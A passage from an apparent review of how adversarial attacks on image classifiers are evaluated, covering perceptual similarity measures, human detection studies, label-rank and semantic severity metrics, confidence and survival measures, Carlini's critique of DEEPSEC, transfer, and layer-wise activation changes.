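|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 150, 150 | 110, 110, 160, 160 | 20 | 28.1 | 0.997 |
| 100, 100, 150, 150 | 110, 90, 160, 140 | 20 | 28.1 | 0.93 |
| 100, 100, 110, 110 | 110, 110, 120, 120 | 20 | 28.1 | 0.996 |
| 100, 100, 110, 110 | 110, 90, 120, 100 | 20 | 28.1 | 0.52 |

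Brightening the whole window barely affects SSIM, because the pattern stays the same. Speckle lowers it a little where the window contains a strong edge and a lot where the edge is faint. This roughly matches experience, since noise stands out more in a clear sky than in grass. But SSIM still compares pixels at the same position, so shifting a picture slightly lowers it. Sen and colleagues found that it didn't fit their participants' answers either.

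### A distance computed by a neural network

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares what happens inside a neural network when it processes each image. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, compute it in four steps:

1. Run both images through an image classifier and record the activations of several layers.
2. At each position in a layer, scale the list of activations so that its L2 norm is 1.
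3. Divide each layer's activations by the square root of the number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join all the layers into one long list per image and take the L2 distance between the two lists.

The original version also weights the activations to fit a set of human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues left out these weights because the distance matches human vision well without them.

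The study tested LPIPS on seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths, including some that bend or recolour the image. Participants saw the original and altered images in either order, for one second each with a quarter-second blank screen in between, then said whether the images were the same. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Participants called only 4.1% of identical pairs different, so guesses made up few of the "different" answers.

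LPIPS had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of "different" answers when the researchers computed it with AlexNet, an early image classifier. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS matched the answers better than the L2 norm did. Because the correlation is based on averages for whole attacks, it is stronger evidence that LPIPS can rank attacks by their typical visibility than that it can predict whether a person would notice the change in a particular image.

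Since LPIPS comes from a neural network, an attacker can fool it as well. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) describes changes that people don't notice but that often reverse LPIPS and similar measures' ratings of which images are more alike. An attack that uses LPIPS to limit its changes may therefore find ones that people see but LPIPS rates as small, and it will score well in any comparison that measures visibility with LPIPS. Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks of this kind and rightly tested both in their human study.

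### What human raters noticed

The largest of these human studies covers attacks with no norm limit. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings from 346 people on six attacks that recolour a picture or redraw it with an image generator. The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 trained to resist small perturbations. After tests for colour-blindness and comprehension, each participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones from a single attack on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Six more images served as attention checks. Participants didn't see the original next to the altered version.

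Fazlija and colleagues would call an attack imperceptible only with evidence that the average ratings of real and altered images were within 0.2 points of each other. They used an equivalence test, which assumes the gap is larger than 0.2 points and checks whether the data rule this out. An ordinary significance test can't supply this evidence, because a small study can miss a difference that exists. All six attacks failed the equivalence test by a wide margin.

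| Attack | Method | Success rate | Average rating of altered images | Gap to real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | image generator | 8.1% | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | image generator | 42.8% | −1.16 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv | recolouring | 14.2% | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | image generator | 45.2% | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | recolouring | 30.8% | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| NCF | recolouring | 92.2% | −1.69 | 2.72 |

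The gap is a better guide than the rating alone. SemAdv's images got a slightly higher rating than ACA's, but the people who saw ACA's images also trusted the real photographs less. Attacks may also need to make more obvious changes to fool a robust model, so the same attacks might be harder to spot against an ordinary one.

Fazlija and colleagues conclude that success against the model doesn't correlate with how well a change escapes notice, but their figures suggest a trade-off. Across the six attacks, the rank correlation between success rate and gap is 0.71. NCF had the highest success rate and the largest gap, and AdvPP had the lowest of both. Six attacks are too few to establish a trade-off, but the results are no evidence that success and escaping notice are unrelated.

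The study also shows that automatic measures can disagree badly with people's judgments. NCF ranked first on an overall score combining eight of these measures, although people found it the easiest to spot. The researchers also compared 15 measures, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, with people's ratings of individual images. The highest rank correlation was 0.46, for a newer measure called TOPIQ on SemAdv's images. The correlation for SSIM on the same images was 0.07. For each of the other five attacks, no measure reached 0.3.

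Some of this weakness may come from noise in the ratings. The study collected about 3,050 ratings for 1,839 of NCF's images, which is fewer than two per image and too few for a reliable average. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because AdvPP's images had about ten ratings each and the best measure there still reached only 0.10.

Fazlija and colleagues tried replacing human raters with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images. GPT-4o would cost at most about $5 per attack, compared with about £215 for people. It correctly classified 96% of the real photographs and at least 88% of the altered images from four of the attacks. But it flagged only 61% of ACA's images and 29% of AdvPP's, which people also found hardest to spot. Newer models may do better.

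### The question changes the answer

Detection rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend heavily on what researchers ask participants. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tests attacks on models that process both images and text. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks with an L-infinity budget of 16 on a 0–255 scale. They picked out 84% of AnyAttack's images, 54% of SSA-CWA's, and only about 30% of those from M-Attack and M-Attack-V2.

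This is good evidence that attacks with the same budget can differ in visibility, but the 30% doesn't mean that 70% of the images would pass as genuine. The researchers told participants that exactly half of the 40 images were altered and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. In fact, all 40 were altered. Participants had to pick half the images, so the four rates had to average 50% whatever they saw. Even if every attack had been obvious, the least obvious one could still have scored 30%.

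In a separate test, participants labelled 25 clean images and 25 images altered by M-Attack-V2. They identified 42% of the altered images at a budget of 16 and 27.4% at a budget of 8. These figures describe one attack directly, but interpreting them requires knowing how many clean images participants wrongly flagged, because if they had also flagged 42% of those, they would have been guessing.

A norm is a reasonable substitute for human judgment when an evaluator compares weaker and stronger versions of the same perturbation on the same image, because only the strength changes. An average LPIPS distance is better supported for comparing attacks that change images in different ways, at least for the kinds of attack that Laidlaw and colleagues tested. None of these measures is reliable enough to replace human raters for a claim that people can't see a change, or for attacks that recolour or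 redraw an image.

### Is success unrelated to visibility?

In the medical-imaging study by Curl and colleagues, an attack's success seems to have almost nothing to do with how much it degrades the image. This finding is based on correlations across 3,500 combinations of models, attacks, datasets and budgets. The models included transformers, which divide an image into patches and weigh the patches against each other.

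| Pair | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM and PSNR | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| SSIM and L2 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| PSNR and L2 | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| Success and SSIM | −0.17 | 0.05 |
| Success and PSNR | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Success and L2 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Curl and colleagues conclude that the three image measures belong together and that success is separate. But the link between PSNR and L2 is arithmetic. They resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so PSNR had to fall whenever L2 rose, and the rank correlation between the two is exactly −1.0000. The linear correlation is only −0.92 because PSNR depends on the logarithm of L2. SSIM could have behaved differently, as the four-pixel example shows, but every attack here could alter the whole image and the budget varied sixteenfold, so SSIM mostly reflected the size of the budget.

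The correlations with success may also be weak because the models, which nobody had fine-tuned on the medical images, misclassified most of those images before any attack. That would also explain why the success rate barely rose with the budget.

The comparison between attacks supports this explanation. When Curl and colleagues tested altered images on models other than the surrogate, six of the seven attacks had average success rates between 80.5% and 81.4%. These six range from single-step FGSM to elaborate methods designed for transfer, and their success rates normally differ by much more. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, for example, the success rates of FGSM and its ten-step version differed by 18 percentage points on VGG-16.

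Only the ensemble attack did better, at 92.3%. It combines the gradients of all the surrogates in a family, and these apparently included the victim's own, since the study used the same models as surrogates and victims. So success rose when an attack could use the victim's gradients and otherwise stayed near 81%, as one would expect if most of the errors existed before the attack.

White-box attacks on the transformers, by contrast, succeeded on at least 99.5% of images even at the smallest budget, so larger budgets could barely raise the success rate. A correlation needs both quantities to vary, but success stayed near its minimum in some runs and near its maximum in others. The 3,500 combinations are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because each set of altered images was tested on three or four victim models. There are only 980 separate sets, so the same SSIM, PSNR and L2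 values appear several times.

A fairer test would use models trained on the medical images, count only the correct answers that an attack turns into wrong ones, and choose budgets at which the success rate is well away from 0% and 100%. It would also calculate the correlation separately for each victim model, so that differences between models don't hide the effect of the perturbation.

### Do attacks that distort images alike behave alike?

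Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2024), in *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, looked for groups of attacks that cause similar distortions and also have similar effects. If such groups exist, an evaluator could test a defence against only one attack from each. They ran 12 attacks with many different settings on 100 CIFAR-10 images and two classifiers, which gave 22,200 altered images per classifier. For each altered image they recorded 12 measures of distortion, including four norms, a variant of PSNR and a forerunner of SSIM that omits the two constants. They also recorded whether the attack succeeded and whether either of two detectors flagged the image.

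They first clustered the images by distortion. They then trained a model to predict success from the distortion measures of one attack's images, tested it on another attack's images, and did the same for detection. Two attacks would belong together if their images fell into the same clusters and a model trained on either attack could predict the other's results.

Only the Boundary attack and HopSkipJump predicted each other's detection fairly consistently. Both search along the boundary between labels using only the victim model's answers. On one classifier, the predictions in the two directions scored 0.64 and 0.70, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On the other classifier, a ResNet-50, the scores fell to 0.41 and 0.23.

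Other pairs of attacks matched on only one classifier. FGSM and BIM, its iterative version, predicted each other's detection with scores of 0.50 and 0.60 on the ResNet-50, but only 0.00 and 0.12 on the other model. Puccetti and colleagues conclude that distortion measures don't justify leaving any attack out of a test.

That advice is sensible, but the experiment doesn't rule out useful groups, because the attacks ran with very different budgets: 0.001 to 0.01 for FGSM, 0.001 to 0.1 for BIM and 0.01 to 10 for PGD. BIM and PGD are almost the same algorithm, yet the detectors flagged about 64% of BIM's images and at least 99% of PGD's. PGD's larger budgets may explain most of that gap.

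The predictions of success are even less informative. Nine of the 12 attacks succeeded on at least 90% of their images, so a model that always predicted success would have looked accurate for nearly any pair. To find out whether the methods differ, Puccetti and colleagues would have needed to give the attacks the same budgets and choose settings where a fair number of them fail.

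## How wrong is the model's new answer, and does the error last?

Two attacks may change an image by the same small amount and fool a model equally often, yet cause very different errors. Mistaking one dog breed for another rarely matters, but misreading a stop sign can kill someone. Some errors also last longer than others.

### How far does the original label fall?

*FDA* (2019), by Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu, proposes two measures based on ranking the labels by their logits. The old label's new rank (OLNR) is the original label's rank after the attack. The new label's old rank (NLOR) is the rank that the newly predicted label had before the attack.

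Suppose a model ranks its five labels bowl, eggnog, thimble, wool, viaduct for a picture of a bowl. Each row below shows a possible ranking after an attack.

| Ranking after the attack | OLNR | NLOR |
|---|---|---|
| eggnog, bowl, thimble, wool, viaduct | 2 | 2 |
| eggnog, thimble, wool, viaduct, bowl | 5 | 2 |
| viaduct, bowl, eggnog, thimble, wool | 2 | 5 |
| viaduct, wool, thimble, eggnog, bowl | 5 | 5 |

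Each of the four counts as one success. But when the model ranks "viaduct" first and "bowl" second, the attack has promoted a very unlikely label while leaving the correct one close behind. Ganeshan and colleagues point out that PGD can do this when it targets the label the model ranks least likely.

They average both ranks over the misclassified images. With 1,000 labels, a few extreme images can dominate the average. If the original label falls to rank 2 on 99 images and to rank 1,000 on one, the mean OLNR is about 12, though no image has a rank near that.

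Mopuri and colleagues avoid this problem by counting images instead of averaging ranks. Their fooling rate at rank K is:

FR@K = images whose original label is no longer in the top K / all images

FR@1 is the ordinary label-change rate. Plotting FR@K against K gives a curve, and a larger area under it means that the attack pushes the original label further down. They computed the curve up to K = 100 for seven attacks on four ImageNet classifiers, using 10,000 images that the models had classified correctly. These are the areas:

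| Attack | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| I-FGSM-LL | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| FGSM | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| GD-UAP | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| UAP | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| DeepFool and CW (each) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

I-FGSM-LL takes small steps towards the least likely label. UAP is the universal perturbation built from DeepFool, and GD-UAP is one that needs no sample images.

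DeepFool never pushed the original label below rank 3, and in almost every case it only swapped the top two labels. This is because it stops just past the nearest decision boundary, which usually separates the original label from its closest competitor. At that point the new label is barely ahead and the original label is still second. PGD keeps increasing the loss for as many steps as it is given, so the original label can keep falling long after the model's answer has changed.

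CW's low area of 0.02 depends more on how the researchers set up the attack, so it is a poor guide to what CW can do. CW's results varied a lot with the learning rate, which controls the size of its steps. Higher rates improved its scores on all their measures but eventually distorted the images badly. The researchers mention a stronger version in their supplement.

The area also combines how often an attack succeeds with how far it pushes the original label down the ranking. Suppose one attack flips the prediction on 40% of the images and sends the original label below rank 100 each time. Another flips the prediction on every image but sends only 40% of the labels that far, leaving the rest at rank 2. Their curves differ only near K = 1, so their areas are almost the same. FGSM's area of 0.19 on ResNet-152 could therefore mean that it flipped few predictions or that it didn't push the original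 labels far down. Dividing FR@K by FR@1 would separate the two.

### Close in meaning or close in appearance

A fall in the correct label's rank can look worse than it is. About 12% of ImageNet's 1,000 labels are dog breeds, so the correct breed could drop to rank 100 with only other breeds above it. Mopuri and colleagues therefore also measure how far apart the old and new labels are in meaning.

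They use WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy from general to specific. The Wu-Palmer similarity of two words depends on how deep they lie in the hierarchy and on the depth of their closest shared ancestor:

similarity = 2 · depth of shared ancestor / (depth of word 1 + depth of word 2)

If two breeds both lie at depth 10 and their closest shared ancestor is at depth 9, their similarity is 18 / 20 = 0.9. If a breed at depth 10 and a vehicle at depth 8 have their closest shared ancestor at depth 3, their similarity is 6 / 18 = 0.33. The measure, called QI-Wup, scores an image 1 if the similarity between its old and new labels is below a threshold and 0 otherwise, then averages the scores.

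Mopuri and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7 because 95% of pairs of ImageNet labels fall below it. A new label picked at random would therefore count as severe about 95% of the time, which is a useful baseline for their results. The two universal perturbations caused the most semantic damage, but universal perturbations tend to push all kinds of pictures towards the same few labels. When the researchers applied UAP to 50,000 images, GoogLeNet's answers covered only 17% of the available labels. A label that hardly depends on the picture will usually be unrelated to it, so a high score doesn't mean that the attack was designed to find a distant label.

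DeepFool and CW generally did the least semantic damage, which is consistent with their effect on ranks. PGD had the largest area on all four networks, but Mopuri and colleagues found that much of its success came from confusing similar categories, such as breeds of dog. It could push the correct breed far down the ranking while the network still answered with another breed of dog.

WordNet also knows nothing about appearance. DeepFool made GoogLeNet confuse brain coral with jackfruit, which have a Wu-Palmer similarity of only 0.46 but look alike, since both have a bumpy surface. For such cases, Mopuri and colleagues propose a visual measure, QI-Vis, which they take from the classifier itself. Its last layer has a list of weights for each label, and the label's score rises when the activations of the previous layer line up with those weights. Two labels with similar weights thus respond to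 similar visual patterns. The similarity of labels i and j is the cosine of the angle between their weight lists:

Vis(i, j) = (W_i · W_j) / (‖W_i‖ ‖W_j‖)

QI-Vis scores an image 1 if this visual similarity is below 0.1. Brain coral and jackfruit have a visual similarity of 0.23, so the error is mild under QI-Vis but severe under QI-Wup. The setting of the photographs also affects visual similarity. "Yurt" and "alp" have a similarity of 0.137, perhaps because photographs of both tend to show open landscapes and sky.

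Which network is most vulnerable also depends on the measure, since ResNet-152 had the least semantic confusion of the four but the most visual confusion. Some of that difference may come from the threshold, which the researchers chose from GoogLeNet's similarities and then applied to every network. The similarity of a given pair had an average variance of 0.0006 across the four networks, which the researchers treat as evidence that the results are largely consistent. But that is a standard deviation of about 0.024, a quarter of the threshold, so many pairs with similarities near 0.1 could count as mild on one network and severe on another.

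Neither measure accounts for harm. An edible mushroom and a poisonous one may be close together in WordNet and look almost identical, but confusing them can still be fatal. An evaluator who knows how a system will be used can instead score the harm of each kind of confusion and average those scores.

### Severity depends on the target

*Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (Filus and Cruz-Duarte, 2025) uses a graded score, the Dissimilarity Metric, which needs no threshold. It ranks all the labels by how similar their weights in the attacked model's last layer are to those of the true label, then divides the rank of the model's answer by the number of labels. A correct answer scores 0. On ImageNet, the closest wrong label scores about 0.001 and the most distant scores 1.

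They ran five targeted attacks on three ImageNet classifiers. For each true label, they chose the most similar label as a near target and the least similar as a far target. They measured similarity with WordNet or one of three pretrained models: BERT and TinyLLaMA, which process text, and CLIP, which links text to images. The table shows averages over all attacks and classifiers.

| Targets chosen with | Dissimilarity, near | Dissimilarity, far | Targeted success, near | Targeted success, far |
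|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 0.12 | 0.29 | 55.6% | 43.8% |
| CLIP | 0.13 | 0.31 | 55.3% | 39.2% |
| BERT | 0.19 | 0.30 | 47.7% | 40.7% |
| TinyLLaMA | 0.22 | 0.30 | 45.9% | 39.9% |

Switching the same attacks from near to far targets more than doubled the average severity, as measured with WordNet or CLIP. If a paper gives one attack near targets and another far ones, the difference in severity therefore reflects the targets as well as the attacks.

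The choice of target matters most for weak attacks. PGD reached nearly every target, near or far. The single-step gradient attack reached 27% of the near WordNet targets on EfficientNetV2-B0 but only 2% of the far ones, even though it changed the label on about 90% of the images in both cases.

The average Dissimilarity Metric also combines how often an attack succeeds with how wrong the new labels are, because failed attacks count as zero or close to it. An attack that always succeeds with labels at a distance of 0.2 gets the same score as one that succeeds on a fifth of the images with the most distant label possible. These are quite different threats to someone defending a system, and reporting the success rate alongside the average over successful attacks would distinguish them.

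### How confident is the model?

Rank shows the order of the labels but not the gaps between them. Most classifiers convert their logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and researchers call the probability of a label the model's confidence in it. *DEEPSEC* (2019), a platform that Ling, Ji and colleagues built to compare attacks and defences, uses three averages of these probabilities over the n altered images that fool the model:

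- Confidence in the wrong label = (1/n) Σ p_wrong
- Confidence in the true label = (1/n) Σ p_true
- Margin = (1/n) Σ (p_wrong − p_next), where p_next is the highest probability among all the other labels

Here are three attacks on one image, with made-up probabilities:

| | Wrong label | True label | Next-highest label | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 (the true one) | 0.01 |
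| Attack 2 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Attack 3 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.45 (another wrong one) | 0.05 |

Attacks 1 and 3 both have small margins, but only attack 1 is close to returning to the true label. A small disturbance might change the model's answer under attack 3, but most likely to another wrong label, which would defeat a targeted attack but not an untargeted one. For untargeted attacks, the lead over the true label (0.01 for attack 1 and 0.48 for attack 3) is therefore a better sign than the margin of how likely the error is to last.

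Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, summarise all the probabilities in one number, the entropy:

Φ = −Σ p · log₂ p

Entropy is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one label, and it rises as the probability spreads across more labels. If two labels have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, it is about 0.72. But entropy doesn't depend on which label gets which probability, so a model that gives 80% to the right answer and 20% to a wrong one has the same entropy as a model that gives 20% to the right answer and 80% to the wrong one. Entropy can therefore describe how confident a model is in an error only after the evaluator has confirmed that the answer is wrong.

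Averaging the model's confidence in its wrong answers over successes alone can also favour a weak attack. An attack that fools the model only on the easiest tenth of the images may show very high average confidence, while a stronger attack has a lower average because it also succeeds on difficult images. Comparing confidence only on images where both attacks succeed removes this advantage.

### Confidence usually requires a larger change

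Suppose a model has only two labels, and the true one leads by m in the logits. If the model is roughly linear near the image, and g is the gradient of that lead, the smallest L2 perturbation that reaches the boundary has size m / ‖g‖. To put the wrong label ahead by κ, the attack must change the difference by m + κ, so it needs:

size = (m + κ) / ‖g‖

With two labels, a lead of κ gives the wrong label a probability p with κ = ln(p / (1 − p)). Take m = 3 and ‖g‖ = 2:

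| Confidence in the wrong label | Lead κ | L2 size needed | Share of the effect that can be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.50 | 0% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 2.05 | 27% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.97 | 50% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.80 | 61% |

Going from the boundary to 95% confidence nearly doubles the perturbation. An attack that stops at the boundary will therefore produce a smaller perturbation but lower confidence than one that goes further, even if both move in the same direction. Real networks aren't linear, so the extra perturbation needed to reach a given confidence varies from image to image, but a comparison that reports only size or only confidence will favour the attack designed for that measure.

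The results of Mopuri and colleagues have this problem because PGD could use its whole budget of 10, while DeepFool stopped as soon as it succeeded. DeepFool's area of 0.02 reflects its stopping rule and doesn't prove that its direction was worse than PGD's. One could test whether it was by enlarging DeepFool's perturbations to the size of PGD's and measuring the ranks again.

### Does the error survive blur and compression?

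The last column of the table gives a rough idea of how durable an error is. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, and JPEG compression discards fine detail, so both can remove part of a perturbation. If processing removes a share r of the perturbation's effect, the wrong label stays ahead as long as:

r < κ / (m + κ)

With 95% confidence, the attack in the example can lose almost half its effect. At the boundary it can't lose any. This assumes that the processing weakens the perturbation and leaves the rest of the image alone. It also treats the loss as the same for every attack, although blurring removes a fine speckle much more easily than a broad shift in colour. An attack with lower confidence but a smoother pattern could well survive better, which is why DEEPSEC measures survival directly as well:

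survival = altered images still misclassified after processing / altered images misclassified before it

DEEPSEC measures how often errors survive Gaussian blur and, separately, how often they survive compression. Both measures need a control because blur and compression can cause errors by themselves. If a model gets 15% of the blurred originals wrong, some of the "surviving" errors may come from the blur. An evaluator can limit this by using only images whose originals the model still classifies correctly after the same blur or compression. For targeted attacks, only images that keep the attacker's chosen label should count as surviving errors.

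### What went wrong in DEEPSEC

DEEPSEC tested many attacks and defences together and concluded that all the defences were more or less effective. On MNIST, with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, it measured success rates of 30.4% for FGSM, 75.6% for BIM and 82.4% for PGD. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, Carlini (2019) argues that these figures are far too low. JSMA, in the table below, is an attack that changes a small number of pixels.

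| Attack | DEEPSEC's success rate | Carlini's comparison | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4% | 66% | Carlini's own code on DEEPSEC's model |
| JSMA | 76% | 95% | official code in the CleverHans library |
| BIM | 75.6% | 100% | earlier research |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100% | earlier research |

The FGSM result is the most convincing because it comes from the same model. The figures from earlier research may partly reflect differences between models.

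DEEPSEC also reported no error bars. Carlini ran its FGSM code 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The correct implementation's 66% is almost five standard deviations above that average, too far to be explained by chance, but many of the differences between attacks in DEEPSEC's table could be. If two attacks both vary this much, the difference between single runs has a standard deviation of about 9.6 points. A gap of less than about 19 points is then weak evidence that either attack is better, and BIM and PGD were less than 7 points apart.

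DEEPSEC also ranked two attacks in the wrong order because it calculated their success rates from different numbers of images. LLC takes a single step towards the least likely label, and ILLC takes several. Against a model that DEEPSEC had trained on PGD's adversarial examples, LLC succeeded 39% of the time and ILLC only 16.3%. But DEEPSEC tested only the altered images that had already fooled an undefended model, which were 134 out of 1,000 for LLC and all 1,000 for ILLC. LLC therefore fooled the defended model with about 52 images, and ILLC with 163, about three times as many.

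DEEPSEC also departed from the original method when it built the defended model. It mixed ordinary images into the training, used a smaller network than the method requires, and trained for 20 passes through the data instead of 83.

Carlini also objects that DEEPSEC scored defences by their average performance against many attacks, when an attacker can choose the one that works best. A defence that always stops nine weak attacks but never stops a tenth is 90% robust on average, even though any attacker who uses the tenth will succeed. DEEPSEC's averages also combined attacks under different norms, with about half the weight on L-infinity, 45% on L2 and 5% on L0. Attackers don't choose norms at random, so the combined result is hard to interpret.

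Some of DEEPSEC's perturbation budgets were too large for success to mean much. They went up to 0.6 in the L-infinity norm, and 0.5 is enough to turn any picture solid grey. Once the original object has disappeared, it makes little sense to ask how wrong the new label is. DEEPSEC also found that attacks on MNIST succeeded less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. An attacker with the larger budget can always use the smaller perturbation, so this result points to a fault in the experiment.

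The most serious objection is that DEEPSEC created its altered images on undefended models and then tested the defended models on them, although the paper described the setting as white-box. Carlini raised this on the project's GitHub page in February 2019, under the title *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner*. The maintainer replied that the paper had defined its setting from the start as one in which the attacker knows the model completely but doesn't know that a defence exists. He added that attacks adapted to a particular defence depend heavily on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given adaptation is the best one.

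He has a point about skill, but an evaluator can run ordinary PGD on the defended model itself without a perfect adaptation, and Carlini asks for at least that in his critique. In March, Carlini also replied that a definition in one section wasn't enough when the paper made its general claims without it. A speaker at NDSS, a security conference, had already quoted the paper as evidence that defences work in the white-box setting. The exchange covered only this issue and didn't resolve the faulty implementations.

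The criticism doesn't affect DEEPSEC's formulas for confidence and survival, which other researchers can use with correct code. But DEEPSEC's scores were computed from faulty attacks, so they are a poor basis for ranking attacks on any measure. Carlini sees one use for its tables of defences, as evidence about transfer.

### Transfer as a separate measure

An error lasts in one important sense if it transfers, meaning that it reappears on a model the attacker has never seen. This matters in practice because attackers often have no access to the model they target. The platform *CANARY* scores transfer separately from an attack's effectiveness. It includes at least 30 attacks and 26 measures, and combines the measures using item response theory. In educational testing, this method estimates the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of students together, so that a correct answer to a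 hard question can count for more. An overall score is convenient for ranking attacks, but readers still need the separate results to see which models an attack fools.

A transfer rate belongs to an attack, a surrogate and a victim together. Suppose two attacks have these success rates:

| | Surrogate 1, victim 1 | Surrogate 1, victim 2 | Surrogate 2, victim 1 | Surrogate 2, victim 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
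| Attack A | 60% | 30% | 35% | 55% | 45% |
| Attack B | 50% | 45% | 45% | 40% | 45% |

Attack A would look better in a paper that tests only surrogate 1 on victim 1, but B would look better if the paper tested only surrogate 1 on victim 2. Over all four pairs the attacks tie, although A does best on particular pairs and B is more consistent. The similarity between surrogate and victim may explain some of the variation across pairs.

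An architecture's name doesn't fully specify a surrogate or victim model. Wei and colleagues found that the same attack behaved differently with different software frameworks and settings, such as training length, because the models had learned different features. Two papers that report attacks on "a ResNet-50" may have used quite different models, so researchers should share the exact weights where possible.

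An attack's own settings matter just as much. I-FGSM transferred worse than FGSM in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, perhaps because its extra steps fit the perturbation to details of the surrogate that the victim doesn't share. If a researcher tunes the number of steps for a new attack but leaves an older one at its defaults, the comparison partly measures the tuning. Researchers should try the same number of settings for each attack and choose among them using models that aren't in the final test. Tuning on the victim would give the attacker information that a transfer attack isn't supposed to have.

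The denominator can also change the ranking, as it did for LLC and ILLC. Dividing by all the images gives the attacker's overall success rate, while dividing by only those that fooled the surrogate gives the rate at which existing errors carry over. That second rate uses a different set of images for each attack, and LLC's 134 images may have been ones on which a model is unusually easy to fool. To compare how well errors carry over, an evaluator can use only the images on which both attacks fooled the surrogate.

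A low transfer rate is also weak evidence that the victim model is robust. In the GitHub discussion, Carlini draws a comparison with a computer that stores the bytes of each number in an unusual order. Existing malware would fail on it, but only because nobody had written any for that machine. Similarly, a defended model may resist transferred images only because they were made for a different model, and an attack that uses the defended model's own gradients could still break it.

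## Which layers of the network does the attack disturb?

Two attacks can match in size, visibility, wrong label and transfer but disturb different layers of the network. To find such differences, researchers either compare the activations that the clean and altered images produce in each layer or look for weights with unusual loss gradients. The two methods can point to different layers for the same image.

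### How far the activations move

The disturbance to a layer can be measured as the distance between its activations before and after the attack, but this raw distance depends on how many neurons the layer has. Suppose an early layer has 10,000 activations of about 1, and the attack moves each by 0.01. The L1 distance is 100. If a late layer has ten activations of about 1 and the attack moves each by 0.5, the distance is 5. By this measure, the early layer is disturbed 20 times as much, although its activations moved by 1% and the late layer's moved by 50%.

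Raw distance also depends on an arbitrary scale. Multiplying a layer's activations by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but makes the distance in that layer ten times as large.

Dividing by the size of the clean activations solves both problems:

E_l = ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

Here f_l(x) is the list of activations in layer l for image x. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) uses this formula with the L1 norm. It passes 30 images altered by I-FGSM through the network Inception v3 and compares them with images that contain Gaussian noise (random changes drawn from a bell curve). By the top layer, the attack had caused a much larger relative change than the noise had.

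The paper also tests denoisers, networks that try to clean an image before it reaches the classifier. In white-box tests with a budget of 16, one denoiser cut the average pixel distance from the clean image from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but the classifier's accuracy stayed at about 14%. The small remaining change grew from layer to layer, and at the top it was nearly as large as without the denoiser. A second denoiser, trained to restore the logits, left more pixel noise than the attack had added, but the final layer was disturbed only about as much as by random noise, and accuracy rose to 69.2%. The distance near the output was therefore a much better guide to the classifier's answer than the distance in pixels.

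### Cosine similarity needs a baseline

Many studies instead use cosine similarity, the formula that Mopuri and colleagues applied to the weights of two labels. Applied to the clean and altered activations, it depends only on the direction of the two lists and equals 1 when one is a positive multiple of the other. This makes it easy to compare across layers, but it can rank disturbances differently from the relative distance. Take a layer of two neurons with clean activations of 3 and 4:

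| Altered activations | Relative L1 change | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 8 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 4, 3 | 29% | 0.96 |

The first attack doubles every activation, and cosine similarity misses it entirely.

The cosine can also be high when the activations differ. The lists (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a cosine of 0.995 although the two neurons have swapped values. In many layers no activation falls below zero, so even two unrelated pictures may have a cosine well above 0. An evaluator therefore needs the cosine between unrelated pictures in the same layer as a baseline.

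Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) included such a baseline in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*. They studied ViT-B, a vision transformer with 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. It carries a list of activations for each image patch, plus an extra one, the classification token, which it uses for the final answer. For 500 images, they compared this token before and after an attack. Similarity stayed high in layers 0 to 2, fell gradually in layers 3 to 8 and dropped sharply in layers 9 to 11.

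The shape of that curve may depend largely on the attack, which alters an image until its final representation nearly matches that of a second image from a target class. The attack is therefore designed to cause a large change in the last layers. Islam and colleagues also tested their defence against FGSM and PGD, but they drew the layer curves from this attack alone, so the curves can't show whether other attacks disturb the network at the same depth.

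The result also depends on where in a layer the researcher records activations. Each transformer layer contains an attention block, which mixes information between patches, and a feed-forward block, which processes each patch separately. A residual connection adds each block's output to its input. Islam and colleagues found that the attention and feed-forward outputs changed a lot in later layers, while the sums stayed more similar to those for clean inputs.

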